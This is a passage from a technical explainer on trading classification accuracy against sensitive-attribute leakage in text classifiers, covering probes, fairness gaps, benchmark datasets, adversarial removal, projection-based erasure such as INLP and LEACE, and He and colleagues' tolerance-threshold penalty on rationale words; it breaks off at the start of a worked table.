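# Trading task accuracy against sensitive-attribute leakage in text classifiers: penalties, constraints and the tolerance threshold

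## How text classifiers pick up sensitive attributes, and how leakage is measured

A text classifier is a program that reads a piece of text and assigns it a label from a fixed list. One classifier might read a short biography and output a profession, and another might read an online comment and output "toxic" or "not toxic". Developers train a classifier by collecting many texts with known labels and adjusting the program's parameters until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. During training, the classifier usually also picks up information about a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic such as gender or race that it should not rely on, or should rely on only within a limit. (Much of the literature calls this a "protected attribute".) Debiasing methods try to limit this information, which often reduces accuracy on the task. Someone has to choose how much of the information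 may remain and express that limit as a number.

### Why training on the task alone is enough

Most current classifiers work in two steps. An encoder turns the text into a representation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a smaller component maps that vector to a label. Training minimizes the task loss, which is higher when the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. The task loss contains no term for gender or race, so training does not penalize an encoder for recording them.

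Using a sensitive attribute often makes a classifier more accurate. Where a profession is mostly male, for example, the word "he" helps to predict the profession. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues observe in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) that unconstrained systems tend to learn the simplest associations that predict the labels. In their data, raters judged 8% of all the online comments toxic, but 28.4% of the comments that mentioned homosexual people. A classifier can therefore lower its loss by treating the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, regardless of the rest of the comment.

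A classifier can pick up a sensitive attribute even when that attribute is uncorrelated with the task label. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small neural network to tell happy tweets from sad ones, on data in which race and sentiment were unrelated and both evenly split. From the network's representation, they could then recover the author's race, as inferred from dialect, for 64.5% of tweets, where guessing would give 50%. With a network trained to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user, the figure was 71.5%. When they skewed the sentiment data so that one group dominated each sentiment, recovery rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. The balanced result is more telling, because the labels there gave the network no reason to use race. Presumably the features of wording that carry sentiment also differ between dialects, so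 an encoder that keeps those features also keeps some information about dialect.

### Four places to measure the attribute

The most obvious source of information about sensitive attributes is the input text. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from online biographies, then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. They used equal numbers of men and women within each of 21 occupations so that occupation would not reveal gender. A classifier using only which words occurred reached 65.5% accuracy and a recurrent neural network reached 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were the strongest remaining clues, but many other words correlated weakly with gender, and the researchers judged that deleting them all would not be feasible.

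Most debiasing work measures leakage at the next stage, the representation. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti start from representations that two language models, BERT and DeepSeek, produce from biographies. Before any debiasing, a classifier could predict gender from these representations with 99.4% accuracy.

Leakage can be measured in a third place in models that first select a subset of the input words, called a rationale, and then predict the label from those words only. *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that this selection removed almost none of the gender information. Its gender classifier had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.98 both on full biographies and on only the words selected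 for predicting profession. For toxic comments, the score went from 0.56 on the full text to 0.55 on the selected words.

The last place to measure leakage is the prediction itself, either the label or the scores behind it. In *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2021) measured leakage at two points in the same sentiment classifier. A linear classifier recovered the dialect label for 85.75% of tweets from the representation and for 70.96% from the output scores, with chance at 50%.

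The drop makes sense because the program computes its output only from the representation, so the output cannot contain more information about the attribute than the representation does. If the representation contains no information about gender, neither do the predictions. But the predictions can be free of gender information even when the representation is not, since the final step may not use it. The final step may even use gender without producing unequal errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their network gave weight to the word "women" for professions that it identified about equally well for men and women.

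### Probes, chance level and leakage

All of these measurements use a probe, a separate classifier that researchers train to predict the sensitive attribute. Researchers who treat it as an opponent call it an attacker. They usually finish training the task classifier, freeze it, run texts through it, and train the probe to predict the known attribute labels from the resulting vectors. They then measure leakage by the probe's score on texts that were not used to train it.

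That score means little without the chance level, which is the score a probe would get with no information. For accuracy, the chance level is the share of the largest group, because a probe can get that score by always predicting that group. Leakage is how well the attribute can be predicted compared with chance. Elazar and Goldberg call an attribute "leaked" if a probe beats chance and "guarded" if no probe can.

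Suppose a probe classifies 600 of 1,000 texts correctly, an accuracy of 60%. If the two groups have 500 texts each, always guessing the same group gets 500 right, so the probe gains 10 percentage points and removes a fifth of the errors that guessing would make. If the larger group has 560 texts, always guessing that group gets 560 right, so the same 60% accuracy is a gain of only 4 points and removes 40 of 440 errors, about 9%. With a test set of 100 texts instead of 1,000, a 4-point gain could easily be due to chance.

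The standard datasets differ by more than this. Akbari and colleagues report that the largest group makes up 53.7% of the biographies by gender, 63.07% of one set of tweets by race, and 50% of another. A probe accuracy of 63% would therefore mean no leakage in the first set of tweets but a good deal in the second.

Three further details matter when reading published figures.

- *A score below chance can also be leakage.* If a probe for a two-way attribute is reliably right only 43% of the time on balanced data, reversing its answers gives 57%. Elazar and Goldberg count such scores as equally informative.
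- *The task label can give the attribute away.* If 80% of happy tweets come from one group and 80% of sad tweets from the other, a probe that detects only sentiment will be right about race 80% of the time. For this reason Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their probe on balanced data even when the task data were skewed.
- *F1 has a different chance level.* On data that are 53.7% male, always answering "male" gives an F1 of about 0.70 for men and 0 for women, or 0.35 if one averages the two. F1 scores and accuracies for gender are therefore not comparable.

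A low score also shows only that one particular probe failed, and a stronger probe may still succeed.

### Two gaps between groups

Leakage describes what someone could learn about a person from the classifier's internals or output. How the classifier treats people is a separate question, which researchers study by comparing its predictions across groups, most often with one of two measures. In these measures, Y is the true label, Ŷ is the predicted label and S is the sensitive attribute, with groups a and b.

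The demographic parity gap is the difference in how often the two groups receive a certain label y:

P(Ŷ = y | S = a) − P(Ŷ = y | S = b)

The true-positive-rate gap is the difference in how often people who really belong to class y are correctly assigned to it:

P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, S = a) − P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, S = b)

The second gap differs only in the condition Y = y, which restricts the comparison to people whose true label is y. Equal opportunity, a widely used fairness criterion, requires this gap to be zero. Invented counts for the label "surgeon" show how much the two gaps can differ.

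| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual surgeons | 50 | 200 |
| Surgeons correctly labeled "surgeon" | 30 | 160 |
| Others wrongly labeled "surgeon" | 10 | 20 |
| Everyone labeled "surgeon" | 40 | 180 |
| Share of the group labeled "surgeon" | 4% | 18% |
| True-positive rate | 60% | 80% |

The demographic parity gap, women minus men, is 4% − 18% = −14 points. The true-positive-rate gap is 60% − 80% = −20 points. A perfect classifier would label 50 women and 200 men as surgeons, which would eliminate the true-positive-rate gap but widen the demographic parity gap slightly, to −15 points. When a profession is more common in one group than in the other, a perfectly accurate classifier cannot close the demographic parity gap.

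Real classifiers produce gaps of this size. In the biographies, the simplest classifier that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained recognized 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on the classifier would see a pool more male than the profession. Across professions, the fewer women there were, the worse the classifier did at recognizing them. Deleting names and pronouns narrowed the gaps and left accuracy roughly the same, but this pattern remained.

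When a classifier predicts many professions, each has its own true-positive-rate gap, and papers usually combine these gaps into one number. Shen and colleagues square each gap, average the squares and take the square root. The result ignores the direction of each gap and gives large gaps extra weight. If one profession has a gap of 20 points and another has none, the plain average is 10 and the root mean square is 14.1.

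If the representation contains no information about the attribute, predictions cannot depend on it and the demographic parity gap must be zero. Elazar and Goldberg argue that on balanced data the true-positive-rate gap must also be zero, but that step of their proof fails. A classifier could be right about every member of one group and wrong about every member of the other. If half of each group is truly positive, this classifier labels half of each group positive, so its output reveals nothing about group membership, yet its true-positive rates are 100% and 0%. This extreme example shows that low leakage does not by itself guarantee equal error rates.

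### Three datasets

Most of the evidence on this trade-off comes from three collections of English text, and each assigns the sensitive attribute in its own way.

Bias in Bios contains 397,340 online biographies covering 28 professions, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. De-Arteaga and colleagues extracted them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. The classifier has to predict the job title from the rest of the biography. Gender comes from the pronouns in the text. The researchers call it likely self-identified, since people often write their own biographies in the third person, but they note that they cannot be sure who wrote them and that a two-way label leaves some people out. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) treats the pronouns more cautiously, as a substitute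 for self-identified gender, which nobody collected. Later papers use slightly smaller copies, such as the 393,423 biographies used by He and colleagues.

The second collection consists of tweets with dialect labels, known as DIAL or Moji depending on the paper. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) started from 59.2 million geotagged tweets that 2.8 million US users sent in 2013. They looked up the racial composition of the census area each tweet came from (typically 600 to 3,000 people) and averaged it across each user's tweets. They then used a statistical model to estimate, from these averages and the words in the tweets, how closely each message resembled language associated with each group.

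The resulting labels, African-American English and Standard American English, are proxies for race based on dialect and location. Nobody in the dataset reported their race. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures a "rough proxy" and point out that not all African Americans speak African-American English and not all its speakers are African American. "Race leakage" on these tweets therefore means how well a probe recovers a label that a model inferred partly from the wording. This is probably easier than recovering race itself, and Elazar and Goldberg describe the data as an extreme case.

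The task labels are also automatic. Elazar and Goldberg used 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets whose dialect labels had a confidence above 80%. For the sentiment task, they labelled tweets "happy" or "sad" based on their emojis, then removed the emojis. For the mention task, they recorded whether each tweet addressed another user, then removed the user's name. The Moji version represents tweets using DeepMoji, an encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. Shen and colleagues use 100,000 training tweets and deliberately tie sentiment to dialect: 40% are happy and in African-American English, 40% are sad and in Standard American English, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. Their test tweets are balanced, so a classifier that relies on dialect to predict sentiment loses accuracy on them. Debiasing can therefore raise accuracy on this benchmark,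 but this should not be expected when the test data have the same skew as the training data.

The third dataset, Jigsaw, is named after the Google unit that released it and is also called Civil Comments. According to TensorFlow's documentation, the comments date from 2015 to 2017 and appeared on about 50 English-language news sites. Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers rate 1.8 million of them for toxicity, defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable content that would make someone want to leave a conversation. For about 450,000 comments, workers also marked which genders, sexual orientations, religions, races and disabilities the text referred to. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) explains that up to ten people rated a typical comment. Each published label is the fraction of raters who chose it, so researchers who need a yes-or-no label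 must choose a cutoff, commonly a majority.

In Jigsaw, the sensitive attribute belongs to the people a comment mentions; in the biographies, to the person described; and in the tweets, to the author. This difference affects what a debiasing method should do, since a comment can be toxic precisely because of what it says about a group. He et al. use the 125,071 Jigsaw comments that mention a gender.

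### Two forms of objective, three views of what to limit

Nearly every debiasing method changes what training minimizes. Let D be some measure of the unwanted dependence on the sensitive attribute, such as leakage or one of the gaps. The first general form adds D to the task loss as a penalty:

minimize: task loss + λ × D

The second keeps the task loss as it is and sets a limit:

minimize: task loss, subject to D ≤ ε

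The penalty weight λ (γ in some papers) sets how much task loss can increase for a given reduction in D. The constraint level ε directly limits how much of D may remain. The two forms often but not always lead to the same models. He et al. use the penalty form, with a D that counts only words whose link to gender exceeds a threshold, so their method requires choosing both the weight and the threshold.

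Neither form determines what D should measure, and there are three main views. The first is that the classifier should carry no information about the attribute at all; Elazar and Goldberg call the underlying idea "fairness by blindness". The second, defended by He et al., is that a classifier may use sensitive information only as far as the task needs it. The third is that D should measure unequal errors between groups, such as the true-positive-rate gap, because the information itself is not the problem.

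## The case for removing the attribute altogether

Elazar and Goldberg want decisions on credit, insurance and hiring to ignore any personal characteristic that people consider irrelevant. Deleting explicit mentions of gender or race from the input is not enough, so they try to remove all information about such characteristics from the representation.

### Why the limit should be zero

A developer who allows any leakage above zero has to justify the limit. Suppose a probe can recover gender from a classifier's representation for 55% of biographies, where chance is 50%, and the developer accepts this. A rejected applicant may ask why the developer stopped at 55% and not at 52%, and the developer can't answer that from the data. If the target is zero leakage, the probe should perform at chance, which the group sizes determine, so nobody has to decide how much bias is acceptable.

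Full removal also covers tasks that nobody has anticipated. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras et al., 2018) describes a data owner who sells data to a company that makes predictions, such as which advertised product a person will want. The company maximizes accuracy and may treat some groups unfairly, on purpose or not. The owner can't control the company's model but chooses the representation it receives. If that representation is statistically independent of the attribute, so is anything the company computes from it alone, for any task and with any kind of model. A limit designed for one task doesn't guarantee this for other tasks.

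Privacy is another reason to remove the attribute, because someone with no interest in the task could use the vectors to infer it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs. The same vectors reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, which is part of the patient's treatment history. A partner site could train a probe on its own patients, whose records it has, and apply it to other patients' vectors. The paper's own goal is less than full removal, since it allows the vectors to reveal as much about the tube as the diagnosis does. Vectors computed from text raise the same privacy problem, and equal error rates would not solve it.

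### Adversarial training, step by step

The classic way to pursue zero leakage is to train a probe alongside the classifier and work against it. Besides the encoder and the task classifier, the system has an adversary, a probe that takes part in training and predicts the sensitive attribute from the encoder's vectors. Each training step uses a small batch of texts:

1. The encoder computes the vectors.
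2. The task classifier predicts the labels, and the program computes the task loss, L_task.
3. The adversary predicts the attribute, and the program computes its loss, L_adv, which is high when the adversary does badly.
4. The program adjusts the adversary to lower L_adv and the task classifier to lower L_task.
5. It adjusts the encoder to lower L_task − λ × L_adv.

The last step contains the debiasing. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's objective falls when the adversary's loss rises. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, write the whole procedure as one problem:

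minimize over encoder and task classifier, maximize over adversary: L_task − λ × L_adv

This is the penalty form, with −L_adv as the measure of unwanted dependence.

Most implementations make all the updates in a single pass by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. In the forward direction, this layer leaves the vector unchanged. In the backward direction, which computes how each parameter should change to reduce the loss, it multiplies the gradient by −λ. The adversary therefore receives the ordinary gradient and improves, while the encoder receives the reversed gradient and changes in ways that make the adversary worse.

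A hypothetical example shows the effect of λ. With two groups of equal size, an adversary that has no information has a cross-entropy loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose one encoder gives a task loss of 0.50 and an adversary loss of 0.40, and another gives 0.60 and 0.69. The second hides the attribute completely but is worse at the task. At λ = 0.2, the objective (task loss minus λ times adversary loss) is 0.42 for the first encoder and 0.46 for the second, so training favors the first. At λ = 1, the values are 0.10 and −0.09, so training favors the second. The switch happens at λ ≈ 0.34. Even when an encoder that hides the attribute completely exists, whether training favors it depends on the chosen λ.

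### What a fresh attacker recovered

In 2018 Elazar and Goldberg tested whether information is gone from an encoder's vectors when an adversary fails to recover it. Their encoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word. They trained it against an adversary, froze the encoder, and trained a new attacker on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and development texts.

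The encoder still leaked race even though the adversary's accuracy dropped to around 50% during training and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, but the fresh attacker, working from the same encoder, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The same happened on a second collection, PAN16, which contains tweets by 436 users with known gender and age.

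| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, without → with adversary | Attacker accuracy, without → with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% → 64.7% | 64.5% → 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% → 81.5% | 71.5% → 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% → 75.6% | 60.1% → 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% → 72.5% | 59.4% → 57.3% |

Chance is 50% in every row, so adversarial training removed about 59% of the excess over chance in the first row but only 16% in the third.

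Strengthening the adversary helped unevenly. For race in the sentiment task, none of the larger adversaries did better than the original. Raising λ from 1 to 3 increased the attacker's margin over chance from 6.0 to 10.2 points, and at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier's accuracy stayed at 50%. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, the best result for race and sentiment, but with ten the sentiment classifier failed to train. Overfitting does not explain the gap between the adversary's score and the attacker's, because attackers also beat chance on the texts used for adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should trust the adversary's own score.

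*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, narrows part of this result by applying the gender and age attackers to new texts. On new authors from PAN16, the attackers on the debiased network still reached 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, they fell to within three points of 50%, except for age on blogs (55.1%). On these other sources, attackers trained on the network without debiasing did no better, at 50.3% to 51.6%. Much of the gender and age leakage therefore consisted of patterns peculiar to one sample, which would not affect decisions about new people. Such patterns are still a privacy risk, since someone who knows the attribute for part of a collection can use them to infer it for the rest. The paper did not retest race, where the original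 leakage was largest.

Later work changed the encoder's training objective. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, put a small network, the scrubber, between a BERT encoder and the two classifiers. Its main debiasing term raises the entropy of the adversary's prediction, which is highest when the adversary gives every group the same probability. They also tried a second term that penalizes any probability the adversary gives to the correct group. With only two groups, this term led the scrubber to produce vectors for which the adversary predicted the opposite group, so a new probe could still recover the attribute. The same thing can presumably happen with the plain objective whenever the adversary lags behind the encoder, because −λ × L_adv keeps rewarding a higher adversary loss even after the adversary's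 predictions are no better than chance.

Fresh probes confirmed that scrubbing worked well in most of the tests. On PAN16, the F1 score for gender fell from 0.69 to 0.49 and for age from 0.59 to 0.51, where guessing gives 0.50, while mention detection stayed at about 0.89. On the dialect tweets, race fell only from 0.82 to 0.58. BERT had encoded far more about race than the older LSTM, so more remained even after a larger reduction. Scrubbing also cleaned only the scrubber's output. A probe still recovered race from the encoder's own output with an F1 of 0.70, so anyone who reused that output for another task would get little protection. The researchers prove that their method converges without leakage, but the proof assumes that training converges, that the adversary is always optimal and that its loss is convex in its parameters, which is not generally true of neural networks.

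### Projecting the attribute out

Another family of methods leaves the encoder alone and edits its vectors afterwards. This is erasure, and the best-known version is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It starts by training a linear probe to predict the attribute. Such a probe uses only one direction in the vector space, given by its weights w, and ignores everything at right angles to it. INLP then removes from every vector x its component along w:

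x → x − w(w·x) / (w·w)

If w = (1, 0), for instance, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The old probe now returns the same score for every text. A new linear probe may find another direction that predicts the attribute, so the procedure trains one on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or it reaches a preset number of rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues then call the attribute "linearly guarded".

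Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on word vectors, some associated with men and some with women. A linear probe's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. They had expected this, and they warn that the method does not protect the attribute against nonlinear classifiers. Another nonlinear probe, a kernel-based support vector machine, did no better than chance on the same vectors.

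In the original INLP experiments on BERT vectors of biographies, 300 rounds reduced profession accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2% and the combined true-positive-rate gap between men and women from 0.184 to 0.095. Most of those rounds may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction that joins the average vectors of the two groups. This protected word vectors against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the other relations between words less.

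Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why one direction is enough. They prove that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same mean vector. "Better" here refers to the expected value of any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. An eraser therefore only has to equalize the means, and LEACE is the formula that does so with the smallest average squared change to the vectors:

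r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all vectors. W rescales the space so that every direction has equal variance, P picks out the part that covaries with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result leaves everything else as close to the original as possible. The formula needs no training loop and removes at most one direction when there are two groups. In a test with 18 parts of speech in place of a sensitive attribute, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear probe could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

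On the biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender to chance, lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and cut the true-positive-rate gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors, its accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158. This weakens the reuse argument, because everyone who reuses the vectors will fit their own classifier.

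### Equal means, different groups

Two groups can have equal means even when their distributions differ. For example, suppose each text is represented by one number, x, and the two groups are of equal size. Half the texts in group 0 have x = −1 and half have x = +1, while all the texts in group 1 have x = 0. Both groups then have mean 0.

A linear probe computes a score a + bx and converts it into a probability of belonging to group 1. Its average cross-entropy is

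¼ ln(1 + e^(a−b)) + ¼ ln(1 + e^(a+b)) + ½ ln(1 + e^(−a))

The function ln(1 + e^t) curves upward, so the average of its values at a − b and a + b is never less than its value at a, and the two are equal only if b = 0. Any use of x therefore increases the loss. The best choice is a = b = 0, which gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the same as assigning each group a probability of ½. Setting b = 1 raises the loss to 0.753. But a probe that is also given x² can identify every member of both groups with a cutoff at ½, because x² is 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1. INLP would find no direction to remove from these data, and LEACE would leave them unchanged.

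The guarantee also concerns losses, and hard decisions can behave differently. A linear rule that assigns everyone above x = ½ to group 0 and everyone below it to group 1 is right for half of group 0 and all of group 1, or 75% of people. A task classifier that accepted everyone above the same cutoff would accept half of group 0 and nobody from group 1.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that a linear classifier with two labels cannot leak the attribute if the representation is guarded against probes that output only one of two values, a condition the example above fails. The result does not hold with more labels. For example, texts might form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with one group in the upper right and lower left and the other group in the remaining two. The two groups have the same mean, yet a classifier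 with four labels, one per quadrant, reveals the group of every text. Each label's score is linear, but choosing the highest of four scores is not. The guarantee therefore does not cover profession prediction on the biographies, which has 28 labels.

The guarantee has limits even against linear probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that LEACE equalizes the means only on the data used to fit it. A linear probe fitted to the same data must perform at chance, so that result is no evidence that the attribute has been removed. On new data the means still differ, and the squared difference grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples. In tests on face images, the attribute also remained detectable among examples with the same task label for all four encoders. Ravfogel and colleagues had found the same problem with INLP on text, where gender can be hidden across all biographies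 but still detectable among those of nurses. They therefore trained each probe on one randomly chosen profession.

### The settings that decide how much is removed

These methods all aim for zero leakage, but each has settings that determine how close it gets. In adversarial training the setting is λ. In INLP it is the number of rounds. A linear probe on the word vectors was 54.4% accurate after 10 rounds and 49.3% accurate after 35. LEACE gives a developer fewer choices when there are only two groups. With many groups, the developer can remove all the directions that covary with the attribute or only the most important ones, and can apply the formula to one layer of a network or to every layer.

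Han and colleagues tuned these settings as explicit trade-offs. For each method, they kept the model with the smallest true-positive-rate gap among those that lost at most 5%, or at most 10%, of accuracy on development data. On the tweets, the classifier without debiasing had an accuracy of 72.3% and a gap of 38.8 points. INLP had an accuracy of 70.9% and a gap of 14.6 points under the 5% limit, and 61.9% and 8.7 points under the 10% limit. They used the accuracy limit to choose how many projections to apply, so a method designed for complete removal was tuned to a tolerance for lost accuracy.

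The formal definition also includes a tolerance. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell call a representation guarded when a given family of probes can extract less than ε of information about the attribute from it. Somebody has to choose both ε and the family. The claim that zero leakage removes the need to decide on acceptable bias therefore holds only in the ideal case. In practice, developers still make that decision when they choose a probe, a stopping point and a margin within which a score counts as chance.

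### Stronger probes and nonlinear erasure

Defenders of full removal can reply that these are failures of particular tools, since a stronger probe may find what a linear one misses and a nonlinear eraser may remove what a linear one leaves behind. Elazar and Goldberg already recommended checking every debiased encoder with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data. *Shielded Representations* (2023) adapts projection by keeping INLP's loop but training a neural network as the probe. It moves each vector along the network's gradient at that vector, so the direction of the edit can differ from text to text. Newer methods include Obliviator, LEOPARD and an autoencoder that Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) present in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*.

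The reply is right about the direction of progress, since Simai and colleagues judge that nonlinear methods remove more in practice than linear ones. But they also judge that earlier nonlinear methods offered little assurance of complete removal, so a user could not tell whether the attribute was gone or just harder to find. Belrose and colleagues doubt that a general solution exists, noting that erasers built for one family of nonlinear probes have not worked well against others. They conjecture that protecting vectors against every nonlinear probe without destroying the vectors is computationally infeasible, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to find something that no feasible probe can decode.

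Simai and colleagues prove that their own method removes the attribute completely if the erased vector is exactly independent of the attribute and the original vector can be perfectly recovered from the erased vector and the attribute together. Training only approximates both conditions, and a weight again sets the balance between them. The proof also assumes that everything else in the text is independent of the attribute. When it isn't, they acknowledge, no method can remove the attribute completely and keep everything else. The assumption fails for biographies because most surgeons in the data are men, so profession alone is evidence of gender.

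## The case for using sensitive words only as far as the task needs them

He and colleagues accept that a classifier may have to keep some sensitive information. Their 2022 method follows the principles that a classifier should ignore sensitive information that is not useful for the task and, where the task needs such information, use as little of it as possible.

### When a gendered word is also the evidence

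The main example is the sentence "He is a congressman and he is good at singing." Both "he" and "congressman" reveal gender. If a debiasing method blocks all such words, a profession classifier has little left except "is good at singing" and may well predict "singer". Losing the pronouns does little harm, because they are linked to the job only through statistics about who holds it, but "congressman" is the only word that names the job.

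Another example from He et al. is "Stephen is a professor at NYU where he teaches". They treat "professor" as a word that often predicts gender, and want the classifier to rely instead on "NYU" and "teaches", which point to the same profession but are more neutral. *InterFair* (Majumder, He and McAuley, 2022), a later paper by three of the four researchers behind that method, describes two ways a debiased classifier can fail. It can give the right label by relying on heavily biased words, or the wrong label by relying on neutral ones. Blocking every gendered word prevents only the first failure.

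He and colleagues took their inspiration from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), which measured how closely GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors computed from web text, associates the names of 50 occupations with women. The associations had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in those occupations in the United States. The vectors therefore contain stereotypes and accurate facts about the labor market in the same numbers, and erasing one would damage the other. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan said that developers should "treat biases as part of the language" and set out explicitly what is acceptable. The 2017 paper suggests doing this with mathematical rules against discrimination in decisions, or with separate modules that contain rules of conduct. He and colleagues introduced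 the limit on which words a classifier may read, which is not part of either suggestion.

Recent work on large language models supports the view that ignoring groups can be a mistake. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, note that the compulsory draft in the United States applies only to men, and that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl a terrorist. A toxicity classifier that cannot tell who a comment is about would have to treat the two insults alike. The researchers tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing ways of reducing bias may backfire when differences between groups matter. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers an explanation: models may be able to recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. Across four benchmarks,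 models did better when the procedure separated identifying the relevant differences from making the decision.

### Selecting words before predicting

He and colleagues must be able to identify the words a classifier uses before they can limit them. They use the design from Bastings, Aziz and Titov's *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019), which trains two networks together. An extractor reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being selected. A second network predicts the label from the selected words alone, because the program multiplies the vectors of all other words by zero. The selected words are called the rationale, which should be short but sufficient for a correct prediction.

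Training needs gradients, and a strict yes-or-no choice has none. Bastings and colleagues therefore give each word a random number z that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. They start with a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b, which the extractor computes for each word. They stretch it to run from l, slightly below 0, to r, slightly above 1, and then move everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1. The probability that a word drops out has a simple formula:

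P(z = 0) = F(−l / (r − l)), where F(k) = 1 − (1 − k^a)^b

With a = b = 0.5 and a stretched interval from −0.1 to 1.1, for instance, P(z = 0) is 0.157, so the word is selected with probability 0.843. A word counts as selected whenever z is above zero, even if the program passes on only a scaled-down version of its vector. When the trained model makes predictions, it sets z to 0, 1 or a value in between, whichever is most likely, instead of drawing it at random. If a value in between is most likely, the model uses an average value.

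This design gives a developer a list of the words behind each prediction, which adversarial training and projection do not. Most other explanation methods estimate after the fact which words mattered. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) test 16 variants of such methods on hate speech classifiers and warn that the explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision. In a rationale model, the second network receives only the words on the list.

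But the extractor reads the whole text, so it could, in principle, leave out "nurse" because "he" appears a few words earlier. Gender would then affect the prediction even though the rationale contains no gendered pronoun.

### The algorithm, step by step

He et al. build two of these models, one for gender and one for the task. For the classification tasks, all the networks are bidirectional LSTMs with GloVe vectors as input.

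1. They train a bias model, which predicts gender from the words it selects. These words are the bias rationale. Its loss is the gender prediction loss plus a sparsity term that discourages long selections.
2. They freeze this model. From then on it serves only to indicate how strongly each word in a text points to gender.
3. They set up a task model with the same design, which predicts the profession or the toxicity label. The words it selects are the task rationale. Its own loss, C_t, is the task loss plus another sparsity term.
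4. For each word i, the program turns the two selection probabilities into energies.
5. It compares the bias energy with the tolerance threshold A and computes a penalty, D(i).
6. It adds up the penalties, multiplies the sum by γ, adds the result to C_t and adjusts the task model to lower the total.

A word's energy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor does not select it. If p_t is the probability that the task model selects a word and p_b the probability that the bias model does, then

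task energy: e_t = −log(1 − p_t)

bias energy: e_b = −log(1 − p_b)

With natural logarithms, a selection probability of 0.2 gives an energy of 0.223, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693, and one of 0.99 gives 4.605. The energy goes to infinity as the probability approaches 1.

The penalty for each word is

D(i) = e_t + (e_b − A) if e_b > A, and 0 otherwise

and the full loss is

C = C_t + γ × (sum of D(i) over all words in the text)

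He and colleagues call A the bias tolerance threshold. They usually write it as −log(1 − a), where a is the bias probability at which the penalty begins. A threshold of −log(1 − 0.5) = 0.693 penalizes using any word that the bias model selects with probability above one half.

### The congressman sentence with numbers

Suppose the two extractors give the words in the congressman sentence these invented probabilities. The last two columns show the penalty at A = 0.693 and at a more tolerant threshold, A = −log(1 − 0.9) = 2.303.

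| Word | Bias probability | Bias energy | Task probability | Task energy | D at A = 0.693 | D at A = 2.303 |
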